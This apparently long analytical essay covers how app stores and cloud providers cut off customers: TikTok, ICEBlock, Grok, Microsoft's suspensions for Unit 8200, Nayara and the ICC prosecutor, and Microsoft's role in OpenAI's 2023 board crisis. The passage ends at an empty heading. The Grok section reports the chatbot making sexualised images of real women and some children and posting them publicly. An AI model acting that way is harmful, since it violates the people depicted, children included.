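On 20 January, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days and to tell TikTok's suppliers in writing that they had not broken it, but Apple and Google still did not restore the app to their stores. People who already had TikTok could keep using it but could not get updates through the stores, and some sellers asked thousands of dollars for second-hand phones with the app installed. In early February TikTok offered its Android app for download from its own website, which it could not do for iPhones.

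Both stores restored TikTok on 13 February, 26 days after removing it. Attorney General Pam Bondi had assured them in writing that they would not be penalised. In government letters to suppliers that became public that July, she went further, writing that the companies had committed no violation and that the Justice Department was giving up any claims against them.

The law had not changed, and a president's promise does not bind the next administration, which might have sued over conduct from 2025. The stores also had reason to be cautious because a few weeks of commissions on TikTok were small compared with a penalty in the billions, so even a slight chance of enforcement justified waiting. Bondi's letters evidently convinced them that the chance was negligible. Trump extended the pause in enforcement several times until a joint venture led by American investors took over the US business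 in January 2026.

### ICEBlock

The government used no statute against ICEBlock. Aaron submitted the app in February 2025. Apple first rejected it, then questioned him for about five weeks, with its lawyers on some of the calls, and approved it in April. Reports in the app covered a five-mile radius and expired after a few hours. Aaron compared the app to the police alerts in Waze and Apple Maps.

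The app had about 20,000 users when CNN reported on it on 30 June. Senior officials attacked it the same day, and Bondi warned on television that Aaron had better "watch out". According to EFF, more than a million people had signed up by early October.

On 24 September a gunman fired on an ICE facility in Dallas, and two detainees died. Officials blamed apps like ICEBlock, though Aaron's lawyers say nobody has produced evidence of a connection. On 2 October Bondi told Fox News, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app", and added that Apple had done so. Apple also removed several similar apps, and Google removed apps for tracking immigration agents. Aaron had been writing an Android version of ICEBlock but gave it up because he expected Google to refuse it.

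Apple told Aaron that ICEBlock broke guideline 1.1.1, one of the two it had used against Parler. It said information from law enforcement showed that the app's purpose was to give officers' locations, which "can be used to harm such officers". Aaron's lawyers noted that the guideline requires more than that, since it covers content *likely* to harm a targeted group. They also pointed out that Apple kept Waze and its own Maps, where drivers report police. But Tsai noted that Apple already banned apps for sharing the locations of drunk-driving checkpoints, and was surprised that ICEBlock had lasted so long.

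Apple publishes figures on the apps it removes at governments' request. In 2024 it removed more than 1,700 apps at the request of foreign governments. According to the complaint, it had never reported removing one at the request of the US government. ICEBlock appears to be the first American app Apple removed because the US government demanded it.

Apple very likely would not have acted on 2 October without Bondi's call, because officials had been making the same safety argument since June and eight days had passed since the shooting. But the dates don't show whether anyone threatened Apple. The complaint, which Aaron's lawyers filed in March 2026, alleges threats or inducements but does not describe any. The Justice Department had not released its messages to Apple by then.

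An explicit threat may not have been necessary. ICEBlock was free and earned nothing, so Apple gave up almost no revenue by removing it, while a hostile administration could have hurt Apple through tariffs, investigations or regulation. Because Apple had so little to lose by removing the app, even a small chance of retaliation would be enough reason to do it.

Apple later gave a fuller explanation in a July 2026 letter to Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee (Alvarado, 2026, *Apple Faces Scrutiny for Removing Apps Alerting Users to ICE Operations*). *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the company removed the apps because of concerns about agents' safety after the Dallas shooting, including concerns the administration had raised. Raskin challenged this explanation in September and called for an independent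 review (Mendes, 2026, *Apple faces renewed scrutiny over removal of ICEBlock from the App Store*).

### The lawsuits over the ICE apps

Aaron sued Bondi and other officials on 8 December 2025. Apple is not a defendant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App* (2025). Aaron argues that the government violated the First Amendment by coercing Apple into suppressing his speech and by threatening to prosecute him. He wants the court to bar officials from pressuring Apple or any other distributor of the app.

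The government has asked the judge, Dabney Friedrich, to dismiss the case. Its lawyers argue that Apple had its own reasons to moderate its store and that Aaron merely assumes official criticism caused the removal. They also argue that no official said anything a listener could reasonably take as a threat. Aaron's lawyers reply that Bondi publicly claimed credit for the removal and described Apple as complying. Both sides finished their written arguments on the motion in April 2026. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* showed no ruling by mid-November.

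In a similar case that moved faster, the company behind Eyes Up, an app that archives ICE activity, and the organiser of a Chicago Facebook group sued in Illinois over the removal of the app and the group. In April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that officials had unconstitutionally coerced Apple and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Trump Admin In Battle Over ICE Monitoring Tools*. He barred the officials from further coercion. The government settled that November and agreed to make the order permanent, according to Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026).

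The settlement helps future developers more than it helps Aaron, who has no order of his own. It restrains only the government, so Apple can keep excluding such apps. Even if Apple relents, an app that depends on users' reports has lost much of its value after a year without updates or new downloads.

### Grok and the sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted the results publicly on X, and people could also make such images in the separate Grok app.

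On 9 January 2026 three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until X fixed the problem. They pointed out how quickly the two companies had removed the ICE-tracking apps. Advocacy groups made the same request a few days later. Both stores' rules forbid sexual images of people who have not consented, so the case for removal under those rules was at least as strong as the case against ICEBlock.

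Neither company removed either app or announced any other action. X first limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes on X, whether or not the user paid.

Apple had taken action without announcing it. In a letter to the senators that NBC News later reported, it disclosed that it had found X and Grok in breach of its guidelines and had demanded a plan for better moderation. It judged that X had largely fixed its problems, but it rejected an update to Grok and warned xAI that it could remove the app without further changes. Apple approved a later version of Grok.

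This was coercion rather than a cut-off, because Grok stayed in the store. Outsiders at the time thought the two companies were ignoring their own rules, and might never have learned otherwise if the senators had not asked questions.

Apple was only partly responsible for X's retreat. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation, and California's attorney general opened another on the day X announced its new limits. Any of these actions could have made Musk's companies lose money or users, even if no app store had acted.

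Apple also had reasons to treat X more gently than ICEBlock. X has hundreds of millions of users, who would have noticed its removal. X and xAI were also suing Apple at the time, alleging that it used its store against them.

### The claim that Apple favoured ChatGPT

Musk complained in August 2025 that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI to reach first place in the App Store. Users of X quickly replied that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had done so that January. Two weeks later X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. The suit alleged that the two defendants had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

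The suit alleged two kinds of favouritism. The first was the agreement that built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software, where the voice assistant Siri can pass questions to it. X and xAI called the agreement exclusive in effect. They argued that it gave OpenAI a huge supply of users' questions, which a developer can use to improve its models, and kept rivals from reaching the same scale. The second was in how Apple ran its app store. They alleged that Apple left X and Grok out of its recommended lists, manipulated the rankings and was slow to approve Grok's updates.

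Apple denied favouring anyone and said its deal with OpenAI was not exclusive. In January 2026 Apple announced that Google's Gemini models would power a new version of Siri. The announcement weakens the claim that Apple had reserved the iPhone for OpenAI, but it does not show what rivals lost before then.

The allegations about rankings are harder to judge. An app can slip down a list because the store's owner has demoted it or because fewer people want it, and only Apple has the data to tell which. X and xAI might have obtained that data through the lawsuit, but they settled with Apple. They announced on 14 September 2026 that they had resolved their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). By then xAI had become part of Musk's SpaceX and been renamed SpaceXAI.

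xAI and Apple did not disclose the terms of their settlement (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). OpenAI asked to see them, but the court refused because it considered the settlement irrelevant to the remaining case (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). Apple may have paid, promised Grok better treatment or given nothing. The settlement is therefore poor evidence of whether Apple favoured ChatGPT.

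The claims against OpenAI survive. A jury in Fort Worth will hear them in March 2027 before Judge Mark Pittman, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Because Apple is no longer a defendant, the trial will probably focus on the ChatGPT agreement and less on how Apple ranks and reviews apps.

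## Microsoft's withdrawal of cloud services from a military unit, a refiner and a court official

In 2025 Microsoft disabled some services used by an Israeli intelligence unit because it judged that the unit had broken its terms. It also suspended services to an Indian oil refiner after the European Union sanctioned the company. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him, though Microsoft disputes part of that account.

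Microsoft rents out storage and computing through its cloud, Azure, much as Amazon does. It also sells the email and office software that many organisations rely on, so by withdrawing that software it can stop a customer's staff from working even if the customer hosts nothing on Azure.

### Unit 8200 and the recorded phone calls

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The newspaper had investigated jointly with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Amnesty International. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, described a system that collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. The military intercepted the calls itself. It used Azure to store the recordings in a closed-off area and analyse them with AI, according to eWeek's *Microsoft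 Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*.

Microsoft had already looked into its work for the Israeli defence ministry that year, after employees and outsiders raised concerns. In May Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged, however, that it could not see into software that customers run on their own servers, or into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

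The August report contained a more precise allegation, which concerned Microsoft's own data centres. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The reviewers still did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers not to look at their content in this kind of investigation. They searched Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages instead. Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported parts of The Guardian's account, by showing that the ministry was using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands.

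Microsoft could not inspect the customer's own servers, just as Anthropic later could not inspect the Pentagon's classified networks. It also chose not to inspect what the customer kept on Azure. A cloud company's billing records show how much a customer stores but not what the files contain. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get under its privacy commitments. Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but without those sources Microsoft would probably have stood by its finding of no breach.

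On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Smith announced that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" specified subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry still buys software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation, and Microsoft still helps protect Israel against cyberattacks. The company also gave ministry representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with its terms.

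Microsoft could be more selective than Amazon had been with Parler, probably because the ministry bought its services as separate subscriptions.

The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and its sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's summary refers only to reports of a planned transfer to "a competing cloud platform". If The Guardian's account is right, the unit moved the recordings long before Microsoft acted, and the cut-off did it little harm. The military still had its means of interception and, presumably, the recordings. Microsoft ended its own part in storing the calls, as many of its employees had asked, but no public evidence indicates that the surveillance stopped.

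After the review, Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national-security contracts and set up a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. It is also re-examining how it manages staff security clearances in some countries. Microsoft did not explain this step in detail, but an employee with a clearance may be unable to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. That matters because Microsoft won't read the customer's files and so has to rely on what its staff know.

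### Nayara Energy's lost email

Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in western India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. According to S&P Global, the company has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and about 7 percent of the country's fuel stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara, and on 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned the refiner in a new round of measures against Russia, mainly because of that stake.

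Microsoft then suspended its services. Nayara's staff lost Outlook email and Teams messaging, and the company turned to the Indian email provider Rediff as a stopgap, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Rediff could not supply the contents of the old mailboxes, only new ones. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was keeping it from its own data and from tools whose licences it had fully paid for.

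It is not clear that EU sanctions required Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services. The sanctions bind companies established in the EU and business done there, and Nayara was an Indian company buying from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. Nayara called the suspension a "unilateral interpretation" of European rules and argued that neither Indian nor American law justified it. But Microsoft has large operations in Europe and stood to lose far more from a sanctions case there than from a dispute with one refiner. Apple and Google had made a similar calculation when they kept TikTok out of their stores after President Trump promised not to enforce the ban.

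Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act for an interim order restoring the services. On 28 July the court issued notice to Microsoft, which asked the company to respond but did not decide the dispute. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the hearing.

Microsoft restored the services 12 days after the EU's sanctions and two days after the court's notice. The outage lasted between two and 12 days. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* says it began on "Monday", which would make it two days long if that was 28 July. But by then Nayara had prepared a petition and the court had acted on it, so Microsoft may well have stopped the services earlier.

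Nayara withdrew its petition once Microsoft's services were restored (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), though it described the outcome as a victory in court (WorldECR, 2025). The court left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. It never ruled on whether Microsoft could suspend a customer in India over European sanctions, so the next Indian company in this position will have no precedent to rely on.

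It is unclear why Microsoft reversed course, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up the decision. Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reports that Microsoft also announced it was in discussions with the EU about continuing the service, so European officials may have given it some reassurance. Parler had sued Amazon just as quickly without success, but Amazon wanted to drop Parler as a customer. Nothing suggests that Microsoft wanted to drop Nayara, so it needed only enough legal reassurance to restore the service.

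Nayara's other suppliers did it more harm than Microsoft did. Shipowners wanted to end their contracts, and the refinery had to cut output because it was running out of places to store fuel, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). A refiner can't replace tankers in a few days, as it can an email provider.

### The prosecutor's mailbox

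The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which the United States has not joined, tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order authorising sanctions over the court's work and sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Once the US Treasury puts someone on its sanctions list, American companies must freeze any of that person's property they hold and generally may not provide the person with services.

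In May the Associated Press, citing ICC staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). It also reported that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft had not answered its request for comment.

Two weeks later, Microsoft (2025) replied in a statement to Danish media that it had been in touch with the ICC since February, throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection". It said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Smith repeated the denial to journalists in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

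The two accounts conflict less than the headlines implied, because the ICC's staff were talking about Khan's mailbox and Microsoft was talking about its contract with the whole court. In its statement, Microsoft accepted that Khan had lost access but did not say who had cut it off.

In February 2026, Microsoft executive Hugh Milward told a committee of the British House of Commons that cutting Khan off was the ICC's decision, "not Microsoft's". Martin Wrigley, a visiting MP, objected that Khan had no reason to stop using his own account and that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions. Milward answered "We did", then explained that the ICC can switch its own users on and off, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

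Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register. The company withdrew its plainest statement about who made the decision and went back to its 2025 wording. It has not publicly replaced the withdrawn statement.

Most likely, Microsoft told the court it could no longer serve Khan, and one of them then disabled his account. Which of them did it matters for Microsoft's reputation with other governments, but less for judging the court's dependence, because an ICC administrator who disabled the account to keep Microsoft within American law would still have been carrying out an American sanction.

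### How the court replaced Microsoft

In October 2025 the court chose openDesk, a package of office and email programs, to replace Microsoft's. Its supplier, ZenDiS, is owned by the German state, which founded it in December 2022 to make German public bodies less dependent on foreign software, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025). Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reported that the court had stopped using Microsoft's software by 25 September 2026, about 11 months after choosing the replacement. The court's old software still worked while it made the change. If Microsoft had switched everything off in May 2025, the court would have had to improvise for much of that time.

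The court also decided to drop the systems of every other company under US jurisdiction, according to the Russian trade publication CNews in *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). But even a European supplier, the Dutch cloud and secure email provider ProcoliX, gave up its ICC contracts that same month because it feared American sanctions, CNews reported in *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026).

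ProcoliX had reason to worry, because Trump's order allows the US government to sanction foreigners who give technological support to anyone listed under it. A sanctioned company can lose its bank, its software and its American customers. The government can use those dependencies to act against a Dutch supplier, much as it uses ASML's dependence on American technology against Chinese chipmakers. openDesk is open source, so no supplier can take back the code, but the court still needs someone to run and maintain it.

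On 9 October 2026 the United States put the court itself on its sanctions list. It had previously sanctioned 17 persons under the order, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a sanctions blog. The new listing froze all the court's property in American hands. By default it would also have stopped American companies from supplying the court with software, but the Treasury issued exemptions on the same day. One of them, General License 14, covers telecommunications and enterprise software, as OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026) announced. (OFAC is the Treasury office that runs sanctions.)

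The software licence has no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state news agency report citing the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. The US State Department told the newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions where these serve American economic and security interests. The court could therefore legally have kept Microsoft. But the Treasury can revoke a general licence at any time, so the court's email would have depended on permission from the government sanctioning it. Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) described the sanctions as a six-month ultimatum to the court and its supporters, though the court had less to lose because it had already left Microsoft.

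Banking was harder to replace. In early November the Dutch government had only weeks to find a way for the court to keep receiving international payments, and the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the search "challenging", according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). WikiLeaks had earlier had the same problem with the card networks.

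### A company's own terms, foreign sanctions and home sanctions

| | Unit 8200 | Nayara Energy | ICC prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Microsoft's terms | EU sanctions | US sanctions |
| What stopped | Some storage and AI services | Email, Teams and access to data | One official's email |
| Substitute | Another cloud, reportedly | Rediff, for email | Proton Mail |
| Outcome | Microsoft kept the services off | Microsoft restored service within 12 days of the sanctions | No restoration reported |

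When a supplier enforces its own terms, it decides what counts as a breach, how much to switch off and when. Contracts that allow immediate suspension, such as Parler's with Amazon, give it very wide discretion. The customer can at least negotiate with the company that made the decision, and can often avoid suspension by changing what it does.

Foreign sanctions put the supplier between two legal systems. Microsoft had to consider both European regulators and a court in Delhi, which helped Nayara because its home court could also put pressure on Microsoft. A customer in a country where the supplier does little business would have less leverage.

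When its home government sanctions a customer, a supplier has hardly any choice. An American company that knowingly violates American sanctions risks criminal prosecution, so the customer should treat a cut-off as almost certain. Concessions to the supplier are useless because only the US government can lift the sanctions or license an exception. American courts can restrain the government, but that takes time, and the customer needs its email in the meantime.

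Milward sought to reassure the committee by saying that Microsoft "would not have a business for very long" if it willingly cut off its customers. This is a good reason to expect Microsoft not to cut customers off arbitrarily, but a company complying with sanctions is not acting willingly. Charlie Maynard, another MP on the committee, objected that the US government has much more power to coerce Microsoft than anyone else does.

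Milward's better argument was that technology is one of America's largest exports, so Washington would hurt itself by cutting off an ally. The software licence for the ICC fits that view, because Washington imposed its harshest measure on the court and still let American software companies keep it as a customer. But the licence also showed that Washington decides whether they can, and another administration, or the same one in a worse dispute, might decide differently.

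### What European governments have done since

Microsoft has tried to keep European governments as customers by promising to resist orders to cut them off. Milward described contractual commitments to defend government customers in American courts, a new governance structure in the EU, and Azure Local, a version of the cloud that can run some work disconnected for a time. Azure Local probably offers the most protection, because it keeps some systems working while a customer looks for another supplier, whereas a lawsuit helps only if a judge acts before the service stops.

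In June 2025 a British member of parliament asked how the government would prevent foreign suppliers from unexpectedly withdrawing software from public bodies. Ministers replied in July that they knew of the reports about Khan's email but understood that Microsoft strongly denied them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). In May 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, according to its *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). The CMA is examining whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", a finding that would let it impose rules on the company's conduct. Such rules could make switching away from Microsoft easier and faster, but they could not protect anyone from American sanctions.

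Some European governments have begun replacing Microsoft's software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which had decided to leave Microsoft before the ICC dispute, finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source programs in October 2025. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million that year. In January 2026 the French government announced that its own video-calling service, Visio, would replace Teams and Zoom across the state administration by 2027. About 40,000 officials then used it regularly.

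These projects mostly concern email, documents and meetings, which are easier to move than the databases and specialised applications that governments run in the cloud. Spending on European alternatives to these is still small. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of cloud services over six years, with freedom from foreign control as one criterion. By comparison, Milward puts Microsoft's latest investment in Britain alone at about £23 billion.

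## What Microsoft did in the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the evening of 21 November he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its only cloud supplier, so it could have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing. No public evidence shows that it did. According to one director's sworn account, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff did much more to change the board's mind.

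Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. It went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk alleges that OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission with Microsoft's help. His lawyers picked many of the exhibits to support that case, while Microsoft's witnesses had reason to play down the company's role. The messages people sent during the crisis are therefore better evidence than either side's later account of them.

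### Microsoft's position before the crisis

OpenAI once changed cloud suppliers without much trouble. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud until 2016. Altman then negotiated $50 million of computing from Microsoft over three years. In 2017 OpenAI asked for far more, to train a system that could beat professional players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI went to Google instead. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, still worried that OpenAI might leave for Amazon and disparage Azure.

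OpenAI gave up this freedom in return for investment. Microsoft put in $1 billion in July 2019, up to $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Under the 2023 contract, OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure and buy supercomputers that Microsoft would build for it, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

During the crisis, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that a significant part would come in instalments as cloud computing, not cash. Semafor gave no exact figure, but OpenAI evidently still had much of the latest investment to lose.

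In exchange, Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the same rights. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had reached AGI.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, which ran the nonprofit that controlled the commercial company. The 2019 and 2021 contracts had allowed Microsoft to appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 contract removed that right. Microsoft could veto some "Major Decisions", including mergers and changes to the company's structure, because these needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent of it when the rule began in 2019. The nonprofit's board still chose the chief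 executive.

The prospect of more money from Microsoft had already influenced OpenAI. Mira Murati, who later became its chief technology officer, testified that in 2022 Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response, though Altman may have exaggerated the condition to motivate his staff.

Microsoft had also made itself dependent on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and that it was taking "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. Microsoft's Copilot assistants ran on OpenAI's models. Cutting off OpenAI would have damaged the company that was developing the next version of Microsoft's own products.

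### The five days

OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outsiders. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman.

Toner testified that the board removed Altman because of a pattern of behaviour, including problems with "honesty and candor", rather than any single event (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). She also said Altman resisted the board's oversight. Sutskever had given the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against each other. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board later hired to investigate, concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

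The directors did not consult Microsoft before dismissing Altman on Friday 17 November. Mira Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The CMA found that the dismissal had nothing to do with the Microsoft partnership. That day, Nadella publicly supported the board's choice of successor, affirming on Microsoft's blog the company's commitment to OpenAI "and to Mira and the team" (Microsoft, 2023).

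Microsoft was privately preparing an alternative. On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state registry opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, because it would have to match their pay and the shares they had yet to receive.

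The directors looked for their own alternatives and discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, and that the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know what they were. A merger would probably have needed Microsoft's approval if its veto right from 2019 still applied.

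On Sunday Altman tried to negotiate his return. Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a new line-up of directors, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). When Altman asked how the board's discussions were going, Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch.

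Just before midnight in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. In the same post, he said Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter to the board. They threatened to quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, and they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati, who signed first, and Sutskever, who signed three days after helping to remove Altman. On Tuesday morning Scott publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire anyone from OpenAI who wanted to come.

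Nadella was by then asking for changes at the nonprofit. Fortune reported on Monday that he had signalled a bigger role for Microsoft in OpenAI's governance but left it unclear whether he wanted seats on the board (Rachyl Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

### How much say Microsoft had over the new directors

On Tuesday Altman texted with Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible directors. GeekWire published an unredacted version of the thread, with the names, after Nadella's testimony. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director the following year.

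Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Smith called Summers "too risky". Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. At 10:03 that night, OpenAI announced that board and Altman's return as chief executive.

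Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff argued that a for-profit corporation had in effect chosen a nonprofit's directors. Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The outgoing directors made the appointments, so they were formally free to do so. But Altman could accept Microsoft's job offer if the talks over his return failed, which gave him good reason to find directors Microsoft would accept. Microsoft's objections probably kept some people off the list. Summers's appointment suggests that Microsoft could not insist on its choice when Altman and the outgoing directors had settled on someone else.

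### Why the job offer worked

Toner gave the most direct evidence of what changed the directors' minds. She testified that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and the rest of the staff "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said the offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

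Without an offer from Microsoft, each employee who quit would have had to find another job and risked losing valuable shares. The offer removed most of that risk and gave everyone the same place to go. In the bargaining model, it improved the outside option of OpenAI's staff, which made them more likely to carry out their threat to quit.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also changed what would happen if they left. Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives had warned the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. A board that distrusted Altman might reasonably have preferred no OpenAI to one that he ran. Toner's reply fits that reasoning, though she may have had other reasons. But if the staff moved to Microsoft together, they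 could continue the same work under Altman, outside the nonprofit's control.

Sutskever testified that he reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called his decision "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). He had opposed the Anthropic merger and did not share Toner's readiness to let the company fail, so the prospect of mass resignations would have worried him wherever the staff intended to go.

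Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He told the court that he made the offer because employees were about to leave and might start a company or join a competitor. In his deposition he described hiring them as "definitely not my preferred thing". His explanation is plausible, because Microsoft stood to gain more from an intact OpenAI than from spending $25 billion to hire its staff. It is also compatible with Toner's account, since Microsoft could have made the offer to protect itself while knowing that it would put pressure on the board.

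The staff might have forced Altman's return without Microsoft. Scott wrote at the time that by the first weekend a "whole horde" of them had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Altman's group was also discussing a new company, which investors would probably have financed. But that company would have needed time to raise money and find computers, and Microsoft could offer both within days. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign stronger and more immediate, but nobody can show that Altman's return depended on it.

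### The computing supply and the licence

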